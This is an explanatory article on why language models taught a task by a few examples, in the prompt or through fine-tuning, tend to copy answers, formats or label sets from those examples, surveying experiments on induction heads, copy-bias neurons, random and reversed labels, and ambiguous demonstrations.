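# Why language models trained or prompted with a few examples produce outputs close to those examples

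## Learning from a few examples, in the prompt or by training

A large language model is a program that continues text. People often give it a new task by showing it a few worked examples, either in the prompt (the text the model receives before it answers) or through further training. With both methods, the outputs tend to stay close to the examples. They may repeat an example's answer or layout, or be correct only for inputs similar to those in the examples. This happens partly because of how models process prompts and how training changes them, and partly because a few examples are rarely enough to determine what the task is. Most of the controlled experiments use small or older models, so a failure in one of them doesn't show that the frontier models of 2026 would also fail.

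A demonstration is an input together with its desired output, and the query is the new input that the model has to answer. Here are three demonstrations from an invented language:

```
big one zud = zud-or-um
small one gib = gib-il-um
small many vok = vok-il-nak
```

The query is "big many wug". Comparing the demonstrations shows that "big" adds -or and "many" adds -nak, so the correct answer is wug-or-nak. The closest demonstration is the zud line, which also begins with "big", and a model that reuses its endings writes wug-or-um. This is copying, which means taking all or part of an answer from a demonstration when the rule requires a different one. A model could also reproduce only the format and write wug-ka-tu, with hyphens in the right places but meaningless endings. Only the correct answer requires composition, which means combining separately learned parts in a way that no demonstration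 does.

Yang, Guo and colleagues built this task in *From Copying to Composition* (2026) and ran it on 17 models with up to about 13 billion parameters. Each prompt was longer than the sketch above, with fourteen lines before the query: six with two endings and eight that introduced a single ending. Across 320 prompts, Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, wrote the copied form 47% of the time and the correct one 3%. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from 2025, wrote the correct form 93% of the time and almost never the copy. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B also gave the correct form far more probability than the copied one, so size does not explain the difference.

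### What a prompt changes and what training changes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Pretraining is the first, large-scale stage of training. It goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

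Earlier text affects the next token through attention. At each position, the model holds a list of numbers representing what it has computed there so far. An attention head scores the current position against every earlier one, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and brings in information from each earlier position in proportion to its weight. A model has many layers, each with many heads. After "big many wug =", information from the end of the zud line raises the probability of -um, while information from the word "many" raises that of -nak.

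In-context learning is adaptation to demonstrations placed in the prompt, with the weights unchanged. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the name standard in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in its 2,048-token window. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method as a way to activate knowledge from pretraining. It is less clear whether the method does only that. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a task from the demonstrations or recognises one from training. The wug task narrows the question a little because every prompt assigns its endings afresh, so a model cannot recall them, though it may well recognise the general kind of puzzle.

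Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, and it changes the weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is a demonstration's input, $y$ its desired output, $y_t$ the output's $t$-th token and $\Phi$ the weights. This is next-token prediction again, over a much smaller collection. The sum runs only over the demonstrations. Training pushes up the probability of those outputs on those inputs, and whatever happens on any other input is a side effect.

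Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, trains far fewer. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a trained correction, so the model computes with $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than either dimension. A square matrix 12,288 numbers wide, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, and its adapter with $r = 4$ holds about 98,000. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter doesn't change the model's behaviour when training begins. Hu and colleagues put adapters on two of the attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3, which cut the file stored per task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

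The choice between adapters and full fine-tuning affects how close a model's outputs are to its examples. According to the review *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), adapters keep a model closer to its pretrained knowledge during instruction training, while full fine-tuning fits the instruction data more tightly. The tighter fit can also mean better performance. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that adapters score 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points below full fine-tuning on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. It also describes a comparison on Llama-2-7B in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 fell short of full fine-tuning, and rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction training. Results from low-rank adapters therefore may not hold for full fine-tuning.

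"A few" examples can mean many more in fine-tuning than in a prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) note in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* that good generalisation from fine-tuning often takes hundreds to thousands of examples. Demonstrations in a prompt affect the model's computation only while they are there, but the model can attend to them directly when it processes the query. Fine-tuning affects every later use of the model, but only through changes to the weights, because the demonstrations are no longer available for attention.

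### Repeating an answer, repeating a form, staying within a range

Outputs can stay close to examples in three senses, and it helps to keep them apart because they call for different remedies.

A model may repeat an answer from its examples. The copied wug-or-um is a case of this within a prompt, and fine-tuning can have the same effect. Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on 3,600 examples about fictional celebrities. For one group of celebrities, the name always came before the description. For another group, both orders occurred, so their names also appeared as completions. In the test, the model was given a description from the first group and scored four possible names. The fine-tuned model was almost never right. Whatever the description, it gave the highest score to a name that had been a completion in training. When the same data was in the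 prompt instead, the model answered nearly every item correctly.

A model may copy the template, length or style of its examples without following the rule behind them. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave models of the GPT-3 generation two sentences labelled X or Y and an instruction that didn't explain what the letters stood for. Many models answered with an X or a Y and were right about half the time. They matched the format, but in this condition neither the examples nor the instruction gave them enough information to do better. Some models without instruction training missed even the format and answered with other letters, such as Z.

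Or a model may apply the rule correctly, but only to inputs like those in the examples. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, Pythia-1.4B learned during pretraining to add a pair of endings to a new word. It did this correctly on at least half of the prompts when the prompt showed the same pair on another word, but only about 1% of the time when the examples left that pair out.

These senses overlap. When a demonstration already shows the pair of endings that a query requires, copying and applying the rule produce the same string, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model did. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs queries for which the two produce different outputs, and many ordinary benchmarks have few of those.

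### How a few examples leave the rule open

Not every output close to the examples is a failure. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the series 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it. Many rules fit this series. Four of them are below, along with which of three other series fit each rule.

| Rule that fits 2-4-6 | 7-9-11 | 10-20-30 | 1-5-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each number is two more than the last | yes | no | no |
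| Even numbers in increasing order | no | yes | no |
| The third number is the sum of the other two | no | yes | yes |
| Any numbers in increasing order | yes | yes | yes |

Further examples help only if they are of the right kind. Adding 8-10-12 and 20-22-24 eliminates the sum rule and leaves the other three standing. A learner who now accepts only series that rise in steps of two is staying close to the examples. If that is the rule, the learner is right to reject 10-20-30. Wason's rule was any increasing series, and under that rule the same rejection is an error. (Three examples in a row that rise by exactly two are still some evidence for the narrow rule, by a probability calculation that comes later with the tasks seen in pretraining.)

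Wason's participants could propose series and hear whether they fitted the rule. Of 29 people, 6 gave the right rule at their first announcement and 21 found it eventually. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) set eleven language models a similar game with one starting series, four rules that fitted it, and up to 45 rounds of guessing and testing. Across 80 games each, success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B answering directly to 73% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, which writes out its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought). The models mostly tested series that their current guess already allowed. When Qwen3-32B used a chain of thought, its own guess ruled out only about one in eight of the series it proposed. Telling it to make each new test an opposite of the last raised its success from 41% to 61%, so a good part of its difficulty came from the evidence it had gathered.

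When a fixed set of demonstrations fits more than one rule, a model answering a single query can't test which rule is right, so something other than the examples must determine which one it follows. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave two GPT-3 models 16 demonstrations in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one set, positive film reviews had the label 1 and negative restaurant reviews the label 0, so the label could stand for sentiment or for subject. On reviews where the two features predicted different labels, both models generally went by sentiment. On tasks with pairs of texts, the plain model, davinci, leaned towards surface features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002, which had also had instruction training, followed the meaning. The demonstrations were equally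 ambiguous for both models, so the difference must come from their earlier training.

These preferences can be changed, within limits. In tests by Si and colleagues, text-davinci-002 used the less favoured feature on 30.5% of test items by default. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with words that named the feature added 24.4 percentage points. Demonstrations that ruled out the other reading had a similar effect, adding 21.1 points.

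People also favor some interpretations of ambiguous examples over others. In Tamkin and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw two ambiguous demonstrations and no useful instruction scored 100% when the hidden feature was negation, presumably because people readily notice a "not". With up to 20 demonstrations, text-davinci-002 outscored the human participants. Every model scored well below an ideal learner, which answers perfectly once the examples leave only one possible task, so the models did not make full use of examples that settled the rule.

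### Outside which distribution?

A common explanation of such failures is that the query was out-of-distribution. A query is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as some set of examples, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Both terms are ambiguous unless the set is specified, because for a language model it could be the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data or the demonstrations in the prompt.

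*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) sorts experiments by the stages between which the data change. It classifies in-context learning as a comparison of pretraining data with test data and treats the training set as empty. The scheme therefore has no category for a mismatch between the demonstrations and the query, which is often the mismatch that matters here. According to the review, studies comparing pretraining data with test data also frequently assume the two differ without checking, sometimes because the developer has never released the pretraining data.

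Whether misspelled text is out-of-distribution depends on which distribution it is compared with. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a 25-million-parameter model from scratch on simple children's stories written by GPT-4. These stories contain essentially no typing errors, so misspellings lie outside that model's pretraining data. They then added errors to the questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, a model pretrained on a vast collection of text. With errors in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. Suresh and colleagues describe these questions as out-of-distribution too, but web text is full of typing errors, and Llama has almost certainly seen many of them. The misspelled questions clearly did not match the demonstrations in the prompt, which kept their correct spelling. The fall in accuracy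 therefore does not show that Llama had never seen such text.

A task can be new to a model and still come from its pretraining distribution. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to infer a linear function from 50 examples in the prompt. Each function corresponds to a direction in a ten-dimensional space, and training used only directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. A function absent from training is therefore still in distribution if its direction lies within that angle. Models trained on a narrow range of angles did well on new functions inside that range and badly on those outside it, although every prompt contained more than enough examples to determine the function.

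## Copying answers from the prompt

Repeating earlier text is usually a good way to predict what comes next, because names, phrases and lines of code recur within a document. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) examined 41.7 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text and found that 31.7% of the tokens completed a two-token sequence that had already occurred in the stretch of text the model was reading, so copying could have helped predict them. Pretraining therefore rewards copying heavily, and a model that has learned to copy may do so even when the rule in a prompt requires a new answer.

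### The induction head

The best-understood copying mechanism is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe it as part of a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) follows the circuit through the text A B C A B, where each letter is a token and the likely continuation is C:

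1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each position some information about the token just before it. The position of C now holds the information "comes after B".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, B, with this stored information at every earlier position. C's position matches, so it gets most of the attention.
3. The induction head raises the probability of the token it has attended to, which is C.

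A model with a single layer can't do this, because the comparison requires information from an earlier layer. The procedure doesn't depend on which tokens A, B and C are, so it works on invented words and random strings as well as on English.

It can also produce the wrong answer in the invented language described earlier, where "big" adds -or and "many" adds -nak. Suppose the query is "big many wug" and the model has already written "wug-or-". In the three demonstrations, -or occurs only in zud-or-um, so a head that matches on -or raises the probability of -um. It doesn't raise the probability of the correct ending, -nak, which occurs only after -il.

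To find induction heads in a model, researchers give it a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of the same sequence. They score each head by the share of its attention that goes from a token in the second copy to whatever came after that token in the first. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, and a few reached 0.98.

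The match need not be exact. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit can combine evidence from long and short matches with the preceding text. The circuit counts only exact matches when its attention weights are very large, but smaller weights let partial matches contribute. Applied to whole demonstrations, this begins to resemble averaging their answers by similarity, which a later section covers. Models can also copy meanings. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a separate set of heads that copy whole words or concepts. When they disabled the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated verbatim.

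Recent models still copy a lot of text. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured copying in seven models' reasoning on long mathematical problems. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, between 20% and 44% of the three-token sequences in the reasoning came from the prompt, and the share rose in every model as prompts grew to 64,000 tokens. These figures measure copying from the problem, though, and are weak evidence of how often these models give a demonstration's answer to a different query.

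### How much of in-context learning is copying?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens, might account for most in-context learning. They studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads formed early in training, just as the models suddenly got better at using earlier text. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of that ability. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was only correlational.

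Şahin and colleagues tested the idea by training two models of 1 billion parameters on the same text. For one model, they left every token that an induction head could have predicted out of the training objective, so that training would not reward copying. At the end of training, this model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. They then gave both models 34 tasks, each with five demonstrations, that required an answer from outside the prompt, such as naming Egypt's capital after examples for other countries.

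On standard prompts the two models scored about the same, 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for the one with less practice at copying. But some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right answer often appeared among the demonstrations by chance. When the experimenters excluded such demonstrations, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the other scored 22.1%, so part of the ordinary model's original score had come from copying answers that happened to be right. The models are small, their scores are low, and the main comparison rests on one training run of each kind, but the results show that a model can learn tasks from demonstrations while being poor at copying.

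*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) seems to find the opposite, that hindering the formation of induction heads during training made in-context learning worse. The disagreement is largely about how to measure in-context learning. That study used the difference in prediction error between early and late tokens of a long text, which Şahin and colleagues found mostly reflects repeated text. When they computed it only on tokens that copying can't predict, the ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared. Direct tests on trained models also point to other components. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) disabled induction heads and function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the demonstrations have in common. Both kinds mattered, but disabling the function-vector heads hurt performance with demonstrations more in all three models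 compared.

### How repetition strengthens a link

In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how repeating a sentence in a prompt changes the probability that a model copies it. When they repeated "Answer is A", the probability that LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, would write A after the next "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Repeating a sentence of random words ten times also greatly raised its probability in every LLaMA and OPT model they tested, up to 65 billion parameters.

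Repetition also has an effect when only part of a sentence recurs. In a further experiment, two tokens stayed the same in each repetition and random tokens replaced all the others. Each time the pair occurred together, the earlier token became a stronger cue for the later one, an effect called token co-occurrence reinforcement. When the two tokens were adjacent, the probability of the later one rose from 0 to about 0.4 after several repetitions. With other tokens in between, it reached about 0.2, and the distance made little difference. An induction head could produce the effect for adjacent tokens, but a literal match on the current token can't explain the effect at a distance. Within the LLaMA family, both effects grew with model size, especially the one at a distance.

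Copying is part of what makes demonstrations useful. Yan and colleagues replaced the questions and option text in demonstrations for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with random tokens, and LLaMA-65B kept its answers to A, B, C or D just as reliably. Changing the option names and the word "Answer:" in the demonstrations greatly weakened this restriction, so it came from the repeated formatting.

The same links can bias the model's choice of answer. Yan and colleagues reordered the options in the demonstrations so that D was always correct, which kept every demonstration valid. With five of these demonstrations instead of ordinary ones, accuracy rose from 60% to 77% on test questions whose answer was D and fell from 64% to 58% on the rest. These changes nearly cancelled out, leaving overall accuracy at about 63%, so the total alone would not reveal that the model had become more inclined to answer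 D.

An uninformative phrase can have a similar effect. When a sentence such as "Looking forward to your choice" came before the answer in demonstrations where D was correct, adding that sentence to a test question made the model more likely to answer D.

Models that use software tools face a related problem. The record of a failed tool call puts the call's text into the prompt, which gives that call an advantage over better ones that don't appear there. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined models with 0.14 to 0.6 billion parameters that tended to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. Between 71% and 91% of the measured shift towards repetition came from having the call's text in the prompt, and the rest came from marking it as a failure.

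### Copying errors and the neurons that promote them

*Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2026) defines a copying error as a wrong answer that is also the answer to one of the demonstrations. The main test is counting vowels. For example, given the prompt "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →", the correct answer is 3. Answering 2 or 5 is a copying error, while answering 4 is an ordinary mistake.

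This definition is easy to apply, but it also counts wrong guesses that match a demonstrated answer by accident. The words in the test have between one and eight vowels. If wrong guesses fell evenly on the seven incorrect numbers, about 14% would match the answer from one demonstration and about 29% an answer from two. For Llama-3-8B the actual shares were 84% and 50%, so accident can't explain all the matches. The measure is much less informative for tasks with two labels, because any wrong label counts as a copying error once the demonstrations include both.

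The researchers suspected that a small group of neurons favours copying over working out the task. (Neurons here are units in the part of each layer that processes every position separately, after attention has brought information together.) They wrote 400 vowel-counting prompts with two demonstrations each, and made sure that the correct answer never appeared among the demonstrated ones. On 300 of them they scored each neuron by integrated gradients, a method that divides responsibility for an output among the parts of a network. For one demonstrated answer the score is

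$$\frac{w}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\frac{\partial\,|\Delta(\tfrac{r}{m}w)|}{\partial w}$$

where $w$ is the neuron's actual value and $\Delta(v)$ is the probability of the demonstrated answer minus that of the correct one when the neuron has the value $v$. In words, the method turns the neuron up from zero in $m = 20$ steps and adds up how strongly the gap responds. The next step was pruning, which means setting the highest-scoring neurons to zero. They tried removing between 1% and 10% of the neurons in each layer in turn, and kept whichever single layer and percentage gave the best accuracy on the other 100 prompts. They then tested the pruned model on other tasks with no further adjustment.

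The gains were sometimes large in small models. With two demonstrations of converting a capital letter to lower case, OPT-1.3B went from 24% to 83%. GPT2-Small went from 10% to 29% on antonyms. Averaged over four tasks on verb forms and plurals, Bloom-560M improved from 50% to 59% with four demonstrations. Llama-3-8B improved less on the same tasks, from 68% to 73% with one demonstration and from 89% to 90% with four. Removing the same number of neurons at random did not help, and neither did fine-tuning the small models on vowel counting.

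Pruning had little effect on most other abilities, although Llama-3-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, rose by 12%. The pruned neurons don't seem to do the copying. A pruned version of Llama 3.1 retrieved facts from long prompts with 98.2% accuracy, compared with 98.4% for the original. The induction heads' contribution to the output also rose slightly after pruning in the two Llama models where Ali and colleagues measured it. They suggest that the neurons act as a shortcut that makes a model repeat an answer from the examples when it is uncertain.

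### Telling copying from composition

Vowel counting detects copying only when the model is wrong. The invented-language test of Yang and colleagues compares a specific copied answer with a specific correct one on every prompt. In the example, these are wug-or-um and wug-or-nak. If a model gives the copied answer probability $p_c$ and the correct one $p_r$, then

$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_r}$$

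A value near 1 means the copied form is far more probable than the correct form, and a value near 0 means the reverse. The measure does not count anything else the model might write. Six of the 17 models scored at least 0.70, eight scored at most 0.30, and three fell in between.

| Family | P(copy), from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.91 (410M), 0.75 (1.4B), 0.73 (2.8B), 0.83 (6.9B), 0.80 (12B) |
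| Qwen2.5 | 0.86 (0.5B), 0.49 (1.5B), 0.10 (3B), 0.02 (7B) |
| OLMo-2 | 0.58 (1B), 0.21 (7B), 0.16 (13B) |
| Qwen3 | 0.50 (0.6B), 0.09 (1.7B), 0.01 (4B), 0.00 (8B) |
| Gemma-3 | 0.09 (4B) |

Size affects copying within the Qwen and OLMo-2 families, but Pythia models of every size copy. The amount of pretraining may partly explain the difference between families. Pythia models were trained on only 300 billion tokens, and OLMo-2-7B was still copying at that point in its own training. But more text isn't enough by itself to stop copying, since Amber-7B and OLMoE-1B-7B were still copying after 1.3 and 5 trillion tokens, respectively.

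To find out which part of the prompt determines the answer, Yang and colleagues blocked the models' attention to selected words while they produced the endings. Without blocking, Pythia-2.8B made the copied form about eight times as probable as the correct one. Blocking attention to the closest demonstration's conflicting ending, the -um in zud-or-um, made the correct form about 13 times as probable as the copy. Qwen3-8B depends instead on the word "many" in the query. Blocking attention to that word turned an overwhelming advantage for the correct form into a moderate one for the copy.

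The Pythia models do use the query. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced a model's internal representation of "many" with that of "one", or the reverse, and checked whether the output changed to match. When a demonstration showed the new combination of endings, the Pythia models wrote the full correct form on 59% to 69% of prompts. When no demonstration showed it, they wrote the correct form on at most 8% of prompts, whereas Qwen3-8B did so on 91%.

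### When copying appears in training, and what overrides it

Saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in pretraining show when each step appeared. The thresholds in this table differ because some abilities never became very reliable.

| What the model can do | Tokens of pretraining |
|---|---|
| Begin the answer with the right word, such as wug (85% of prompts) | 11 billion |
| Add the right ending for the first property alone (70%) | 76 billion |
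| Write a combination that the prompt shows (50%) | 224 billion |
| Add the right ending for the second property alone (70%) | 338 billion |
| Depend more on the query's second property than on the closest demonstration's ending | between 336 and 630 billion |
| Rank the missing combination first of four more often than chance | about 1.5 trillion |
| Write the missing combination without being given options (15%) | about 3.6 trillion |

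By 338 billion tokens, the model had learned every part of the task, but it took about another trillion to choose the right combination more often than chance. An accuracy score would have shown no progress for most of that time, even though the answer had come to depend on a different part of the prompt. In OLMo-3-7B and another open model, Comma, this dependence also changed before accuracy rose. The order isn't a general law of training, because an older OLMo model didn't follow it, and the two changes came at about the same time in a version of the test with symbols instead of endings.

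Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found an earlier and simpler case in three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. Their prompts contained no demonstrations, only sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is Mary, but John occurs twice. All three models favoured the repeated name for a time early in training. After 2,000 training steps (about 4 billion tokens), the smallest chose the correct name only 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Its predictions of ordinary text kept improving during this period.

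Much of this dip occurred because some attention heads were already copying the repeated name, while the head that would later lower that name's probability had hardly begun to work. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the copying heads' outputs with their average outputs on prompts without a repeated name, the models moved towards the right answer. In the smallest model, the head that would later lower the probability gave the name's second mention less than 1% of its attention at the worst point and 85% a thousand steps later. Transplanting the fully trained version of this head into the early models closed between 35% and 68% of the gap to their final performance. Other components must help as well, because the finished models still chose correctly at least 78% of the time with this head disabled.

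Copying also seems to persist in OLMo-2-7B after other influences outweigh it. Silencing the five heads that most favoured the copied ending had as large an effect after about 1 trillion training tokens as after 168 billion, even though the query had come to determine the answer in between. But the two tasks differ in what the model must do besides suppress the copy. In the sentence about the store, Mary is already in the prompt, so lowering John's probability is enough to make Mary the most likely name. The form wug-or-nak isn't in the prompt, so the model also has to construct it.

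### Why suppressing the copy may not be enough

Yang and colleagues tested this difference by continuing the pretraining of SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, for about a billion tokens. They chose the ten attention heads that contributed most to the copied answer and penalised their attention to the closest demonstration's ending. The penalty cut that attention from about a third of the total to less than 1%, but P(copy) still ended at 0.56 and 0.57 in the two runs, and the model never wrote the correct form. Replacing the outputs of 16 induction heads in Pythia-2.8B gave a similar result. The model wrote combinations shown in the prompt 56% of the time instead of 81%, but it wrote the missing combination on only 11% of prompts, up from 5%.

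Replacing 3% of the training text with synthetic documents had a much larger effect. These documents define a set of endings, ask for combinations and give the answers, using words and endings that never appear in the test. SmolLM2-1.7B began with a P(copy) of 0.82. After 50 million tokens of training, about 1.5 million of them from these documents, its P(copy) was near zero and it wrote the correct form on 56% of prompts. After a billion tokens it was right 99% of the time, compared with 1% for the same model trained on ordinary text alone.

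Real documents that only define a term and use it later made no difference. In the smaller model, synthetic documents worked about as well when every combination queried in a document also appeared elsewhere in it. Practice at answering queries from temporary definitions therefore seems to help, even without practice on missing combinations. With direct fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B ranked the right form first more than 90% of the time within 50 training steps of 32 prompts each, so its earlier failure was not due to a limit on what a model of that size and design can learn.

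The improvement was mostly limited to similar tests. The small model got better at versions of the test that used symbols or Quechua, a South American language that also stacks endings. Low-rank adapters trained on the synthetic documents brought five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to between 91% and 100% on the original test, but none of the five improved overall on other tests of composition. On SCAN, which asks models to translate commands into sequences of actions, OLMo-2-7B lost 17 to 22 percentage points.

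Yang and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on exercises in which a passage defines a label or rule and a question depends on it. The model improved by 17.6 points at classifying questions with made-up labels, but its results on the invented language stayed the same.

Ali and colleagues improved performance on many tasks by removing neurons, but suppression failed here. The most likely reason is that their models could already do most of their tasks. A model trained on a lot of English can already form plurals or change a letter's case to some extent, so the demonstrations mainly need to indicate which operation to perform. Removing the tendency to copy then allows an answer that was already fairly probable to become the most probable one. In the invented language, the model has to construct the answer from definitions it has just read, and if it can't do this, it has no good answer to replace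 the copy.

The two studies also used different methods. Ali and colleagues removed neurons and selected the version with the highest accuracy on vowel counting, while Yang and colleagues penalised attention heads chosen because they promoted the copied answer. Neither group tried the other's method on its own task, so the explanation is still an inference, but some of the pruning results support it. In GPT2-Small, pruning more than doubled accuracy at capitalising letters after one demonstration, from 24% to 53%. On naming the capitals of countries, where a model that doesn't know the capital has no other way to find it, accuracy was 11% both before and after pruning.

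## Format, length and reasoning style taken from the examples

A few demonstrations of how to classify film reviews show which reviews are positive, but also that the inputs are reviews, that the answer is a single word from a small set, and that no reasoning comes before it. A model can pick up any of the last three without learning the rule that connects inputs to answers. In some older models, picking these up accounted for most of the benefit of demonstrations on common tasks.

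### Demonstrations with random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much the correct pairing of inputs and labels matters. They replaced each label in the demonstrations with one drawn at random from the task's possible labels, so a positive review might be labeled "negative". They tested six models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Compared with correct labels, random labels lowered performance only slightly, by an average of 2.6 percentage points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

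They then changed other properties of the demonstrations given to two of the models, GPT-J and MetaICL (a version of GPT-2 further trained to learn from demonstrations).

| Change to the demonstrations | Effect |
|---|---|
| Random sentences from unrelated text replace the inputs | 3 to 16 points lower in three of four set-ups |
| Random English words replace the labels | 5 to 16 points lower when the model predicts the label from the input |
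| Only the inputs or only the labels remain | No better overall than having no demonstrations |

The benefit of seeing which labels are possible nearly vanished in tests that reversed the prediction and chose the label that made the input most probable. The model gains less from seeing the labels in this set-up because it doesn't have to produce one.

Min and colleagues concluded that the models had already learned how to do these tasks in pretraining, for example by associating a good review with the word "positive", and that the demonstrations mostly indicated which task to do and how to answer. But several of the models scored little better than guessing on many classification datasets, so bad labels could not lower their scores much. Some losses were also much larger than the averages suggest, including one of almost 14 points for GPT-J on financial news. And random labels don't give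 the model any other rule to follow, so the experiment shows that these models didn't need a rule from the demonstrations, but not whether they could have used one.

### Demonstrations with reversed labels

Reversing every label is a stricter test, because the demonstrations then follow a consistent rule that contradicts what the words mean. If accuracy is still measured against the true labels, a model that adopts the new rule scores well below 50%. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues ran this test with 16 demonstrations per label in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). The accuracy of the instruction-trained text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so the model mostly followed the reversed rule. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of the GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell only to about the level of guessing. These results are compatible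 with the random-label experiment by Min and colleagues, because the biggest model in that experiment was the largest GPT-3, and all the models they tested rely heavily on what label words already mean.

Instruction training had two opposing effects in Google's PaLM models. With meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", the instruction-trained 8-billion-parameter model outscored the plain one by 9.6 points, so it had got better at learning a rule from demonstrations. With reversed labels, no instruction-trained PaLM model scored below chance, while plain PaLM scored as low as 31%. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow reversed ones, even though the training data contained no reversed labels.

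There is no firm size threshold for learning reversed labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters could learn them on some tasks. Partial effects are also common. In Krishna Kumar's *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified film reviews with 92.5% accuracy after eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% after eight reversed ones. The reversed demonstrations disrupted the model's usual answers, but it didn't reliably adopt the new rule.

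### The set of possible answers

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters find the right label when the labels are arbitrary. Their prompts had up to twelve lines such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar". The process has three main steps:

1. In the middle layers, attention heads add information to each label's position about the class of the sentence before it, such as "complaint".
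2. At the query, heads in the upper layers attend to labels whose stored class matches the query's class, and raise the probability of those labels.
3. Other heads lower the probability of the most recent label, which would otherwise have an advantage.

The heads in the second step work like induction heads that match meaning instead of an exact token. Replacing a demonstration's sentence with one of the opposite class changed the models' preference between the labels, while replacing it with another of the same class and length made almost no difference.

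A lookup of this kind can only return labels that appear in the demonstrations. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) tested four models on prompts where the correct word wasn't among those labels. After eight demonstrations with labels drawn from five meaningless words, the task was to name the animal in a description such as "barks, fetches sticks". The models gave the five words between 42% and 67% of the total probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. This response is reasonable, because nothing in the prompt suggests that ordinary words are acceptable.

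The same tendency becomes a problem when the demonstrations leave out a valid answer. Qwen3-8B named the dog correctly 86% of the time when the demonstrations had a balanced mix of "cat" and "dog" labels. Its accuracy fell to 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", and to zero with eight "cat" labels. Placing a single "dog" demonstration just before the query could restore the correct answers, but placing it first had no effect. Liu therefore suggests ending a prompt with a correct demonstration that differs from the others.

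One of the experiments doesn't fit Liu's description of the demonstrated labels as an exhaustive answer vocabulary. When the demonstrations used "cat", "bird" and "fish" but never "dog", Qwen3-8B still gave "dog" a probability of 41% on descriptions of dogs, and Llama-3.2-1B gave it 35%. The models seem to have inferred that the answers were animals and included one that the demonstrations left out. On the same four-way task, random labels cut the accuracy of Pythia-1B from 78% to 46%, which qualifies the random-label result.

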